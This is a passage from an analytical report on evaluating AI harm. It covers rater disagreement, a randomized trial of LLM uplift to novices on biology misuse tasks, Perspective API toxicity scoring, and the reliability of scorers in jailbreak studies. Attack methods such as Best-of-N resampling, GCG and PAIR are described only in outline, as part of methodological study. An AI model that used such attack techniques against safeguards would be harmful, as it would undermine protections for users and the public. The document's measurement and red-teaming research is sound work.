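Some datasets keep every rater's label so researchers can study these differences. The two DICES datasets contain 1,340 conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people, according to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023). *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists others, including D3CODE, which covers offensive language across cultures. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters call a conversation unsafe. With the individual labels, a developer can check whether a scorer predicts the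 share of raters who do, and whether it works equally well for different groups.

Language models used in place of human raters also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the labels that several models gave to the same content, and every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of it. Earlier studies it cites found even more disagreement among people.

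### A laboratory trial of real assistance

Even raters who agree perfectly may be wrong about what an answer enables someone to do. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. An expert would presumably have rated many of these answers highly for usefulness, but it was unclear whether the answers would help a beginner in a laboratory.

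*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks relevant to biological misuse, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

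Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. That group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped somewhat, but the trial doesn't establish this.

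Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Both predictions were much too high. A rough 95% interval for the observed difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with models to 6 points higher, which excludes the 15-point benefit they expected. But the trial can't rule out the 2.25-fold increase in the success rate that their forecast implied, because so few people succeeded in either group. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

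The trial suggests some reasons why an answer that looks useful may not help. Participants had trouble getting accurate advice for their particular problem, and beginners may not recognise a mistake. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. A person rating the text is in a similar position to the second group, since neither has to make a model's instructions work.

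The trial didn't compare human harm ratings of the answers with participants' success, so it doesn't directly validate or refute such ratings. It also tested models from mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and models much more capable than those tested have appeared since. One of the trial's authors adds in METR's account that participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, in which case the trial would underestimate what more practised users could do.

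The trial provides one comparison for judging surrogates, as a single cancer trial would. It cost $1.9 million, so 20 such trials would cost $38 million. METR notes that most of the cost is fixed and adding a model is relatively simple, so testing several models together would be cheaper. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release.

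Completing laboratory tasks is itself a surrogate for harm, since very few people who could complete them would try to hurt anyone. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a larger effect, with models making success five times as likely, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. Their estimate of how laboratory success translates into outbreaks is a judgment that no trial could ethically test.

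### Human ratings or a better scorer

One view is that human ratings, despite their faults, remain the best available standard. Researchers can ask raters to explain their ratings, recruit raters from the groups that an answer might affect, and see where raters disagree. Developers train or adjust many scorers on human labels, so it would be odd to trust such a scorer over those labels without outside evidence. For insults or demeaning stereotypes, people's reactions are a large part of the harm, so a scorer that contradicts everyone affected is almost certainly wrong.

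The opposing view is that a scorer may track real harm better than a typical rater does. Gilardi et al., quoted by Chehbouni and colleagues, suggested that ChatGPT might already label text better than crowd workers. The case is stronger for technical answers, because a crowd worker can't tell whether a complicated procedure would work, while a scorer may have the relevant knowledge or look it up. Testing for agreement with raters would penalise such a scorer. If raters judge 80% of answers correctly, a perfect yes/no scorer will agree with them only 80% of the time, while one that copies most of their mistakes could agree 95% of the time.

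Each view is plausible for a different kind of harm. For offensive content, the ratings of the people affected should usually remain the standard. An expert's check of whether the answer works is a better standard for technical assistance, because the fakes that fooled every scorer give little reason to trust either current scorers or untrained raters.

To find out whether a scorer beats typical raters on technical answers, researchers need answers they can check without relying on either. They could use maths problems with a harmful theme, or computer code that they can run in isolation. Raters and the scorer would label the same answers, and researchers would compare both sets of labels with the known results. Where no such check exists, experts could examine the answers where raters and the scorer disagree, without knowing who gave which label. They would also need to examine some answers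 where both agree, because a convincing fake may fool both.

Laboratory trials could test how well ratings and scores reflect real assistance. Researchers could have raters and a scorer grade the saved conversations without information about who succeeded, then see which grades better predict success. But skilled participants may both ask better questions and do better laboratory work, so the grades could predict success even if the answers made no difference. A more convincing trial would randomly assign people to several models and compare each model's effect on the ratings, the scores and the tasks people completed. If the scores predicted the differences in completed tasks better than the ratings did, across enough models, that would be good evidence for preferring the scorer for this kind of harm.

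## Perspective API: lowering a toxicity score and checking with people

People's ratings are usually the right standard for offensive language. In 2021, DeepMind researchers used them in an early test of Perspective API, a free scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. The researchers lowered the scores of a language model's text in several ways, then asked people whether the text had become less toxic.

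### From comment sections to language models

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help moderators at sites such as Reddit and the New York Times find comments to review, according to *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Tech Brew's 2023 interview with Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Perspective's score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. A comment that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to be seen as toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it isn't necessarily more severe.

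Language-model researchers adopted the tool through *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A model continues each opening 25 times, and Perspective scores the results. One of its main measures, the probability of toxicity, is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. Another, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the openings. Google used the benchmark's openings and Perspective to test its *GLaM* (2021) model. In 2023 Vasserman called this the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models, used by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a review of how researchers came to depend on the tool, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data.

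Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments that people wrote to each other. Its error rates might be different on text from a language model, especially one that developers had changed to get lower scores.

### The 2021 detoxification study

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, started with a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on web text. They tried three ways to make it less toxic:

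1. Training-data filtering. They removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold and trained the model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
2. Output filtering. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.
3. Steering. A method called PPLM adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote, pushing it away from text that a small classifier predicted would be toxic.

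The table gives the probability of toxicity for some of the versions.

| Version | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The automated scores showed almost no remaining toxicity. Welbl and colleagues then collected human ratings for eight model versions, using 300 continuations from each and at least three ratings per continuation. This implies at least 7,200 ratings in total, from a pool of 49 raters. Because high scores had become rare, the researchers oversampled high-scoring text and weighted the results to compensate. The raters agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48).

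The main result supports using the score. With few exceptions, versions with lower average scores also had lower average human ratings, so detoxification had reduced the toxicity people perceived. Because this evidence concerns the effects of interventions, it tests trial-level surrogacy, but the test is small. The versions all came from one model and several shared a method, so they provide less evidence than eight independent interventions would.

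### High scores that people rated harmless

The scores were much less reliable for continuations scoring above 0.75. People found far fewer of these toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of them were false positives. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

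For individual continuations, the rank correlation between scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the standard model to 0.17 with the strictest training-data filter and the output filter combined. It was 0.49 again when the researchers added steering, so stronger detoxification didn't always weaken the correlation. The version with steering had only three continuations in the highest score band, too few to show much about high scores.

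Some of the false positives involved words for minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training-data filter. One researcher read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

### Why precision falls as toxicity becomes rare

Precision falls with the harm rate even when a scorer's error rates stay fixed, and this limits what a developer can gain by lowering the score further. Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and a developer gradually makes a model less toxic. The formula for the observed rate gives these results for 10,000 outputs:

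| Toxic outputs | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 890 | 90% |
| 200 | 160 | 98 | 258 | 62% |
| 50 | 40 | 100 | 140 | 29% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 108 | 7% |

Toxicity falls by 80% between the first two rows and by 80% again between the last two. The number of flags falls by 71% the first time but only 23% the second, because the false flags remain.

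Only eight of the 108 flagged outputs in the last row are toxic. If the developer keeps working to reduce the flags, cutting the total to 50 would mean eliminating at least 50 false flags, perhaps by making the model avoid harmless subjects that the scorer confuses with toxic ones. The score would improve by more than half, but the number of toxic outputs would fall by eight at most. This can happen without anyone exploiting the scorer. Welbl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own results: it was unclear whether even lower scores would mean less toxicity to human readers or only worse side effects.

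### When selection changes the error rates

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but selecting outputs with the scorer changes both. If the developer discards everything the scorer flags in the second row, which has 200 toxic outputs, this removes 160 toxic outputs and 98 harmless ones. The scorer flags none of the 9,742 outputs that remain, although 40 of them (about 0.4%) are toxic, so its specificity on this selected text is 100% and its sensitivity is zero.

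The filter has reduced the toxic share from 2% to 0.4%. But the score now understates toxicity, rather than overstating it as in the earlier example. A developer therefore can't assume that the remaining error always makes a detoxified model look worse than it is.

Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both select and grade the same text. They used Perspective to filter the training data, though, because it most closely matched the evaluation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* criticises this common practice, since a tool that filters training data and then grades the model can't detect what it wrongly removed. Some researchers also trained classifiers on Perspective's labels and tested them against its scores, so the classifiers scored better when they copied its errors.

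Specificity can also fall. Suppose a new version of a model often quotes an insult in order to reject it. If the scorer reacts to the quoted words, it will flag more harmless text than before. To tell this apart from falling precision at a fixed specificity, a developer can calculate:

share of harmless outputs flagged = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − toxic share)

The formula gives 1% for each of the first two rows of the table, although precision falls from 90% to 62%. If people instead found that only 40% of the second version's 258 flags were correct, the result would be about 1.6%, so specificity would have fallen from 99% to 98.4%. When toxicity is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so a rough estimate of the toxic share is enough.

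The same caution applies to the word "gay". Because the total number of flags fell by 86%, the word's share of flagged text would have risen from 4.1% to 30.2% even if the filtered model had produced flagged text containing it as often as the standard model did. The increase alone is therefore not evidence that Perspective had become more biased on the new text, though it shows that a developer who pushed the scores even lower might suppress harmless text containing the word.

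### Side effects on text about and by minority groups

Welbl and colleagues tested how much worse the filtered models had become at predicting different kinds of text. They measured this by loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The model trained with the strictest data filter had about the same overall loss as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The standard model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering increased the loss more for text about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Filtering also worsened predictions of tweets in African-American English more than predictions of tweets in White-aligned English,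 even though the standard model was already worse at predicting the former.

Perspective's own errors probably contributed. It scored 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. When the researchers used these tweets as prompts, the automated scores still suggested a difference after filtering, but the human ratings did not.

| Measure and model | African-American English | White-aligned English |
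|---|---|---|
| Probability of toxicity, standard | 72% | 59% |
| Probability of toxicity, filtered | 22% | 14% |
| Average human rating, standard | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating, filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The two measures' levels aren't comparable, because one uses the worst of 25 continuations and the other averages ratings of single continuations. Each human average also comes from only 100 samples, with a standard error of up to 0.04, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, the human ratings don't support the large gap in the scores.

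A large side effect can cause only a small increase in loss. Suppose an output filter lets through disfavoured text with probability ε. Welbl and colleagues proved that, on a text of n tokens (the word pieces a model predicts), the filter can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n. If the filter passes only one in 100 million texts about women, the loss on a 100-token text about women rises by at most 0.18. That is close to the 0.17 increase that the strictest training-data filter caused on the least toxic documents, yet a model with this output filter would almost never write about women. A developer would have to look at what the model writes to detect this.

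### Updates that changed published results

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective and didn't announce every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The scores published with the dataset in 2020 classed 21,744 prompts as toxic. In February 2023, Perspective classed only 11,676 as toxic, a fall of 46%, although the text was identical.

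Many of the changes were improvements. The score of a sentence beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while some openings full of obscenities that had scored below 0.25 now scored above 0.75. But even when a scorer improves, comparisons can be misleading if researchers mix its old and new scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new method that then scored 28% would have looked better than UDDIA if a researcher compared it with the published 33.2%, even though it was worse.

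This also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the scores of earlier ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from its 37 models when it had been running for only about six months. On its main toxicity measure, 13 scores and 24 rankings changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions, so the changes would have mattered less to someone choosing among them than to someone comparing more toxic models.

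### German text and its English translation

A scorer can also have different error rates in different languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German text much higher scores than equivalent English text. They machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator relying on the scores would have removed about ten times as many German tweets as English translations.

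Nogara and colleagues found almost no difference in toxicity scores between Italian tweets and their English translations, which suggests that machine translation wasn't softening the insults. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of the same subjects. Ten specific values accounted for more than 10% of all German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. The researchers ruled out letters such as "ä" as the cause and found no particular words that explained it, but couldn't investigate further without access to the model.

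The study included no human ratings, so it can't give Perspective's sensitivity or specificity in German. It does show that a threshold set on English text doesn't carry over to German. A model version that answered in German more often than another could look more toxic for that reason alone.

### The closure and what better rules would have saved

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to changes in AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. From January 2027, researchers won't be able to use Perspective to score a new model's outputs or rescore an old model's, so most published scores won't be validly comparable with later ones.

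*Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can run a replacement scorer on the same texts to see where it differs from Perspective, but the archive can't supply Perspective scores for new text. The scores may also come from more than one version of the model. Perspective has no public version number, so the archive can only record when each text was scored, and an update during collection could have gone unnoticed.

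Better rules would have prevented much of this loss. If Jigsaw had numbered every version and kept the old ones available, researchers could have reproduced published scores and used the same version to compare new models with old ones. Releasing Perspective's weights would have made this possible even after the closure. *Bye Bye Perspective API* calls for Jigsaw to release them now, along with its instructions to raters. Those instructions might help explain the differences between languages and dialects.

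Researchers could have kept their comparisons valid without Jigsaw's help. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing outputs with their scores and the date of scoring, and rescoring all available outputs whenever a paper compares methods. If a model's old outputs are unavailable, papers shouldn't present its old score as comparable with new ones. Researchers also need to keep the evaluation procedure consistent. HELM generated five continuations per opening instead of 25 and used Perspective's score for the first section of each text instead of the whole, so its results weren't comparable with those of papers that followed the original method.

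For a benchmark that keeps adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest scoring a fixed control set each time and rescoring every earlier model if the results change. This would take little effort, because a small control set can reveal a large change. Of 500 random openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, Perspective would have rated about 110 as toxic in 2020 and about 59 in 2023.

These rules keep scores comparable but don't make them correct. A frozen version of Perspective would have kept scoring arthropods as toxic. Maintainers could run the old and new versions side by side for a while, so users can tell a change in their model from a change in the scorer. Researchers could also use human ratings of the stored outputs to measure the error rates of any replacement scorer on the same text.

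Other scorers have some of the same problems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* notes that the model behind the "latest" label in OpenAI's moderation service may change. Developers can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight scorer such as Llama Guard, but to compare results from different years, they also need to save its written policy and the threshold.

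## Jailbreak evaluations: thousands of flagged answers checked by people

Researchers who compare jailbreaks often give each method many attempts at a harmful request and count a success if a scorer flags at least one answer. This puts optimization pressure on the score, because the method gets credit for whichever answer the scorer rates most harmful, even if the rating is wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled thousands of flagged answers and judged that most were not harmful.

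### The labelled answers

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's test set of 400 and gave them to four open-weight models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods to get answers, which differ in how much they rely on a scorer's judgments. GCG-REINFORCE uses those judgments throughout its search. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one that a scorer rates most harmful. The paper classifies the other three (direct prompting, GCG and PAIR) as independent of any scorer, although its description of PAIR mentions feedback from a scorer.

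A version of StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the answers that scored above 0.5. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful. Like the HarmBench rubric, this scale measures compliance, so convincing fake answers count as harmful. They therefore can't explain why people rated so many flagged answers below 3.

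The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and used the company Labelbox to label the other 4,272. Labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful.

Of the 6,642 answers, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The 78% figure also conflicts with the paper's statement that each level from 1 to 5 contains fewer answers than the one before, which limits the top three levels to at most 60%. With the shares corrected, StrongREJECT's precision on this set was 22%. This isn't its precision in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure to label at least 105 answers for every combination of method and model.

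### Accuracies near chance

The study then tested four other scorers on the labelled answers: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. A scorer that labelled every answer harmless would have been right 78% of the time, so the study used a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. In this subset, half the answers for each combination of model and method were harmful.

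The scorers did little better on average. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B, although it had agreed with people on 93% of answers in its original validation.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method. AUROC is the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

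Labelling mistakes can't explain results this poor. If 5% of all labels were wrong, and every mistake was a harmless answer labelled harmful, about 330 of the 1,437 "harmful" labels would be wrong. A perfect scorer would still get about 88% on the balanced subset.

The researchers also tracked several methods as their optimization proceeded. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, the scores didn't rise consistently, and the answers didn't become easier to judge. The methods may still have made harmful answers more common, which these ratings wouldn't show because people rated only flagged answers. Suppose a method raises the share of answers that the scorer flags from 1% to 20%, and 22% of the flagged answers are harmful throughout. Harmful answers become 20 times as common, but the average flagged answer is no more harmful. The paper's appendix gives a similar explanation, that these methods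 mostly overcome refusals and don't make the resulting content more harmful.

### Verification bias

Studies of medical tests have long had the same problem with selective checking. Doctors usually send a patient for a biopsy because a scan or blood test was abnormal, so they seldom learn which patients with normal results have the disease. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

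Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan has a sensitivity of 50/55 (91%) and a specificity of 35/60 (58%). But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The sensitivity is then 67/117 (57%) and the specificity is 350/383 (91%).

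The coin-flip study's results can't be corrected this way because nobody labelled any answers that StrongREJECT passed. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged all of the study's harmless answers, so another scorer is unusually likely to flag them too. Suppose a second scorer catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of all harmless ones, but 80% of the harmless ones that StrongREJECT flagged. On the balanced subset it would be right on 90% of the harmful half and 20% of the harmless half, or 55% overall. A scorer with a specificity of 99% could therefore score close to chance in this study. Including only flagged answers also affects AUROC, because it removes the refusals that any scorer could easily tell apart from harmful answers.

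The labels are better evidence about StrongREJECT's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers need to know this share when they count flags as successful attacks, and the study checked the flagged answers.

An audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how much harm people can miss when they check only flagged answers. Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier scored four million answers from a small Qwen model to 400 harmful requests. The researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, including some that both scorers had passed, and left out 37 they were unsure about. The last column below is each group's size multiplied by the share of its labelled answers that were harmful.

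| Flagged by | Answers | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scorers | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Granite only, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 60 |
| Granite only, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 20,300 |
| HarmBench only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,400 |

Granite caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one scorer flagged, and the HarmBench classifier caught 30%. Including the last row lowers their estimated sensitivities to 17% and 6%. These estimates are rough because three harmful answers out of 96 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 1% to 9%. Granite's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 35%, which is still far below 85%.

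To avoid verification bias, researchers need an audit sample that includes a random share of the unflagged answers. They can then combine the two groups:

harm rate = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged) + (share passed × harmful share of passed)

For the four million answers, this gives about 3.7%, compared with 0.7% if researchers assume that every unflagged answer is harmless.

The second term requires many labels when harm is rare. If people found no harmful answers among 300 that both scorers passed, the true rate could still be 1%, or 38,000 of the 3.8 million. That is more than the roughly 29,000 harmful answers the scorers flagged between them. A single case can also change the result substantially. In an example from Cronin and Vickers, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Researchers can use their labels more efficiently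 by sampling more heavily just below the scorer's threshold, as long as they weight the results to compensate.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people label 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two models that attacks seldom broke, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This can reveal harm that the scorer missed, though 100 answers can't rule out a 3% rate of such misses. In the main sample of 600 answers, the researchers re-examined every disagreement between the scorer and the human labels. Such a review can only raise agreement, because it excludes answers on which both made the same mistake.

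Missed harm can also be the larger error. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On answers from a Gemma model, one small scorer never chose "compliance", yet it agreed with the reference scorer on 78% of the answers because most were clear refusals. People then labelled samples drawn from all of the reference scorer's categories in two such sets. After weighting, they found compliance in 27% and 28% of answers, while the reference scorer had found it in 17% and 15% of the same samples. The human figures are imprecise because weighting reduced the samples to the equivalent of only 59 and 33 answers. Counting how often each scorer used each label would easily have revealed the one that never found compliance.

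Changing only the style of harmful answers can also raise a scorer's miss rate, by up to 24 percentage points in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025).

### False flags over thousands of attempts

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and a scorer wrongly flags each harmless answer with probability f. In N independent answers, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

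A scorer with a specificity of 99.9% wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers. If it checks 1,000 safe answers to a request, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%. With 10,000 answers, as in the largest Best-of-N runs, a false flag is almost certain, so the method would appear to have broken a perfectly safe model on nearly every request.

Drawing more answers to the same request makes each flag neither more nor less reliable, because the thousandth answer is as likely to be falsely flagged as the first. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that more attempts also don't make a pass more reliable when a model rewrites a program until it passes a set of tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong programs that passed were penalized.

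More attempts do change which requests count as successes. If an answer to some request is harmful with probability h, and the scorer catches all harm, the share of flags that are false is:

(1 − h)f / (h + (1 − h)f)

The smaller h is, the longer it takes to get a flag and the more likely that flag is to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this result for maths solutions that pass an imperfect checker. The table shows both effects when f is 0.1%.

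| Answers (N) | Chance of a false flag from a safe model | False share of flags, if the request gets one flag per N answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 500 | 39% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |

If a jailbreak method needs hundreds of attempts to get an answer flagged as harmful, most of the successes it adds beyond those found in the first few attempts may be false.

False flags aren't really independent, though, so the first formula can overestimate how many requests will get one. If f averages 0.1% but is 1% on a tenth of the requests and zero on the rest, 1,000 answers per request will produce a false flag on about 10% of requests, not 63%. In the *Escaping Alignment* audit, Granite's errors varied between requests. On the 20 hardest requests, it flagged about 1.4% of answers, and almost all of those flags were false. An average false-flag rate therefore isn't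 enough to predict how many requests a method will appear to break.

Real successes accumulate in the same way, so success rates from different numbers of attempts aren't comparable even with a perfect scorer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% with 392 answers per request, and another had 31% with one answer per request. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 attempts.

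### Correcting success rates for precision

Like Gao, the coin-flip study multiplies attack success rates by the scorer's precision, but it measures precision separately for each method. In the paper's main illustration, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest afterwards.

Separate precision figures are clearly better than a single one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also corrects its results for precision, after finding that its scorer labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals.

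But multiplying the flagged rate by precision can correct too much, because it treats each successful request as if it had only one flagged answer, while a method with thousands of attempts may have many. Suppose Best-of-N gets flagged answers on 90% of requests with a precision of 15%, and another method gets one flagged answer on 60% of requests with a precision of 40%. Multiplication gives 13.5% and 24%, which reverses the ranking. If each of Best-of-N's successful requests had ten flagged answers, and each answer independently had a 15% chance of being harmful, about 80% of those requests would have at least one harmful answer. Best-of-N's corrected rate would then be about 72%, putting it ahead again.

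*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for false flags by estimating the chance that at least one flag in a run is correct. After this correction, repeated sampling still had much higher success rates than single answers. False flags often affected repeated sampling less, because most successful runs contained several flagged answers.

This supports the coin-flip study's recommendation to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. But several flags do not prove success. If a safe model gives 10,000 answers and f is 0.1%, the scorer will flag ten on average and has a 97% chance of flagging at least five. More flags also help less when a request tends to produce false ones. On the hardest requests in the *Escaping Alignment* audit, people found only 2 harmful answers among 97 that Granite alone had flagged. At that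 rate, ten flagged answers would include a harmful one less than a fifth of the time.

A safer approach is to have people read the flagged answers to each request in random order until they find a harmful one or reach a fixed limit. With 100 requests and a limit of ten answers each, this takes at most 1,000 labels per method and model. It directly counts the requests that led to a harmful answer among those checked, without assuming that errors are independent.

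Neither multiplying by precision nor this check accounts for harm that the scorer missed. If a scorer undercounts compliance, as Bin Safi's small models did, correcting for precision can only lower a rate that is already too low.

### Scorers that agree and are wrong

Another common safeguard is to use several scorers and trust them when they agree. The coin-flip study measured agreement among its scorers on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). On several requests, the scorers were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

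Their errors also overlapped more than they would by chance. At most one of the four scorers was right on 971 answers, about 35% of the balanced subset. If each had been right 55% of the time and their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 24%. Verification bias probably exaggerates the overlap, since StrongREJECT had already selected answers that scorers tend to get wrong.

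Studies of other tasks found shared errors without that kind of selection. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the majority of 100 people set the correct label. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If k scorers' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

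k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested scorers on choosing the better of two answers. On a safety dataset, ten open-weight scorers were worth 2.9 votes. Three leading models from different companies were worth only 1.4, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average member. Adding weaker open-weight models to a group of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 67% to 71%, so a varied panel can help a little.

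*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) confirms a jailbreak when at least four of five scorers from different companies rate the answer harmful. If their errors were as correlated as those of the three leading models on the safety dataset (0.60), the five would be worth about 1.5 independent votes. The study argues that using the same panel for every model shifts all the success rates in the same direction and preserves the gaps between models. As with a single scorer, this holds only if the panel makes similar errors on each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that equal overall accuracy isn't enough. The red-team study checks its ranking at every threshold from one vote to five, but that can't reveal an error that all five scorers make on the same model.

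Requiring two scorers to agree can still reduce false flags. In the *Escaping Alignment* audit, 14% of the answers flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier and 88% of those flagged by both. But only about 15% of the harmful answers caught by at least one scorer were flagged by both. A panel that requires agreement may therefore be useful for confirming particular jailbreaks, but the answers it doesn't flag need their own audit before anyone uses it to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed.

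### Keeping only the requests that scorers judge well

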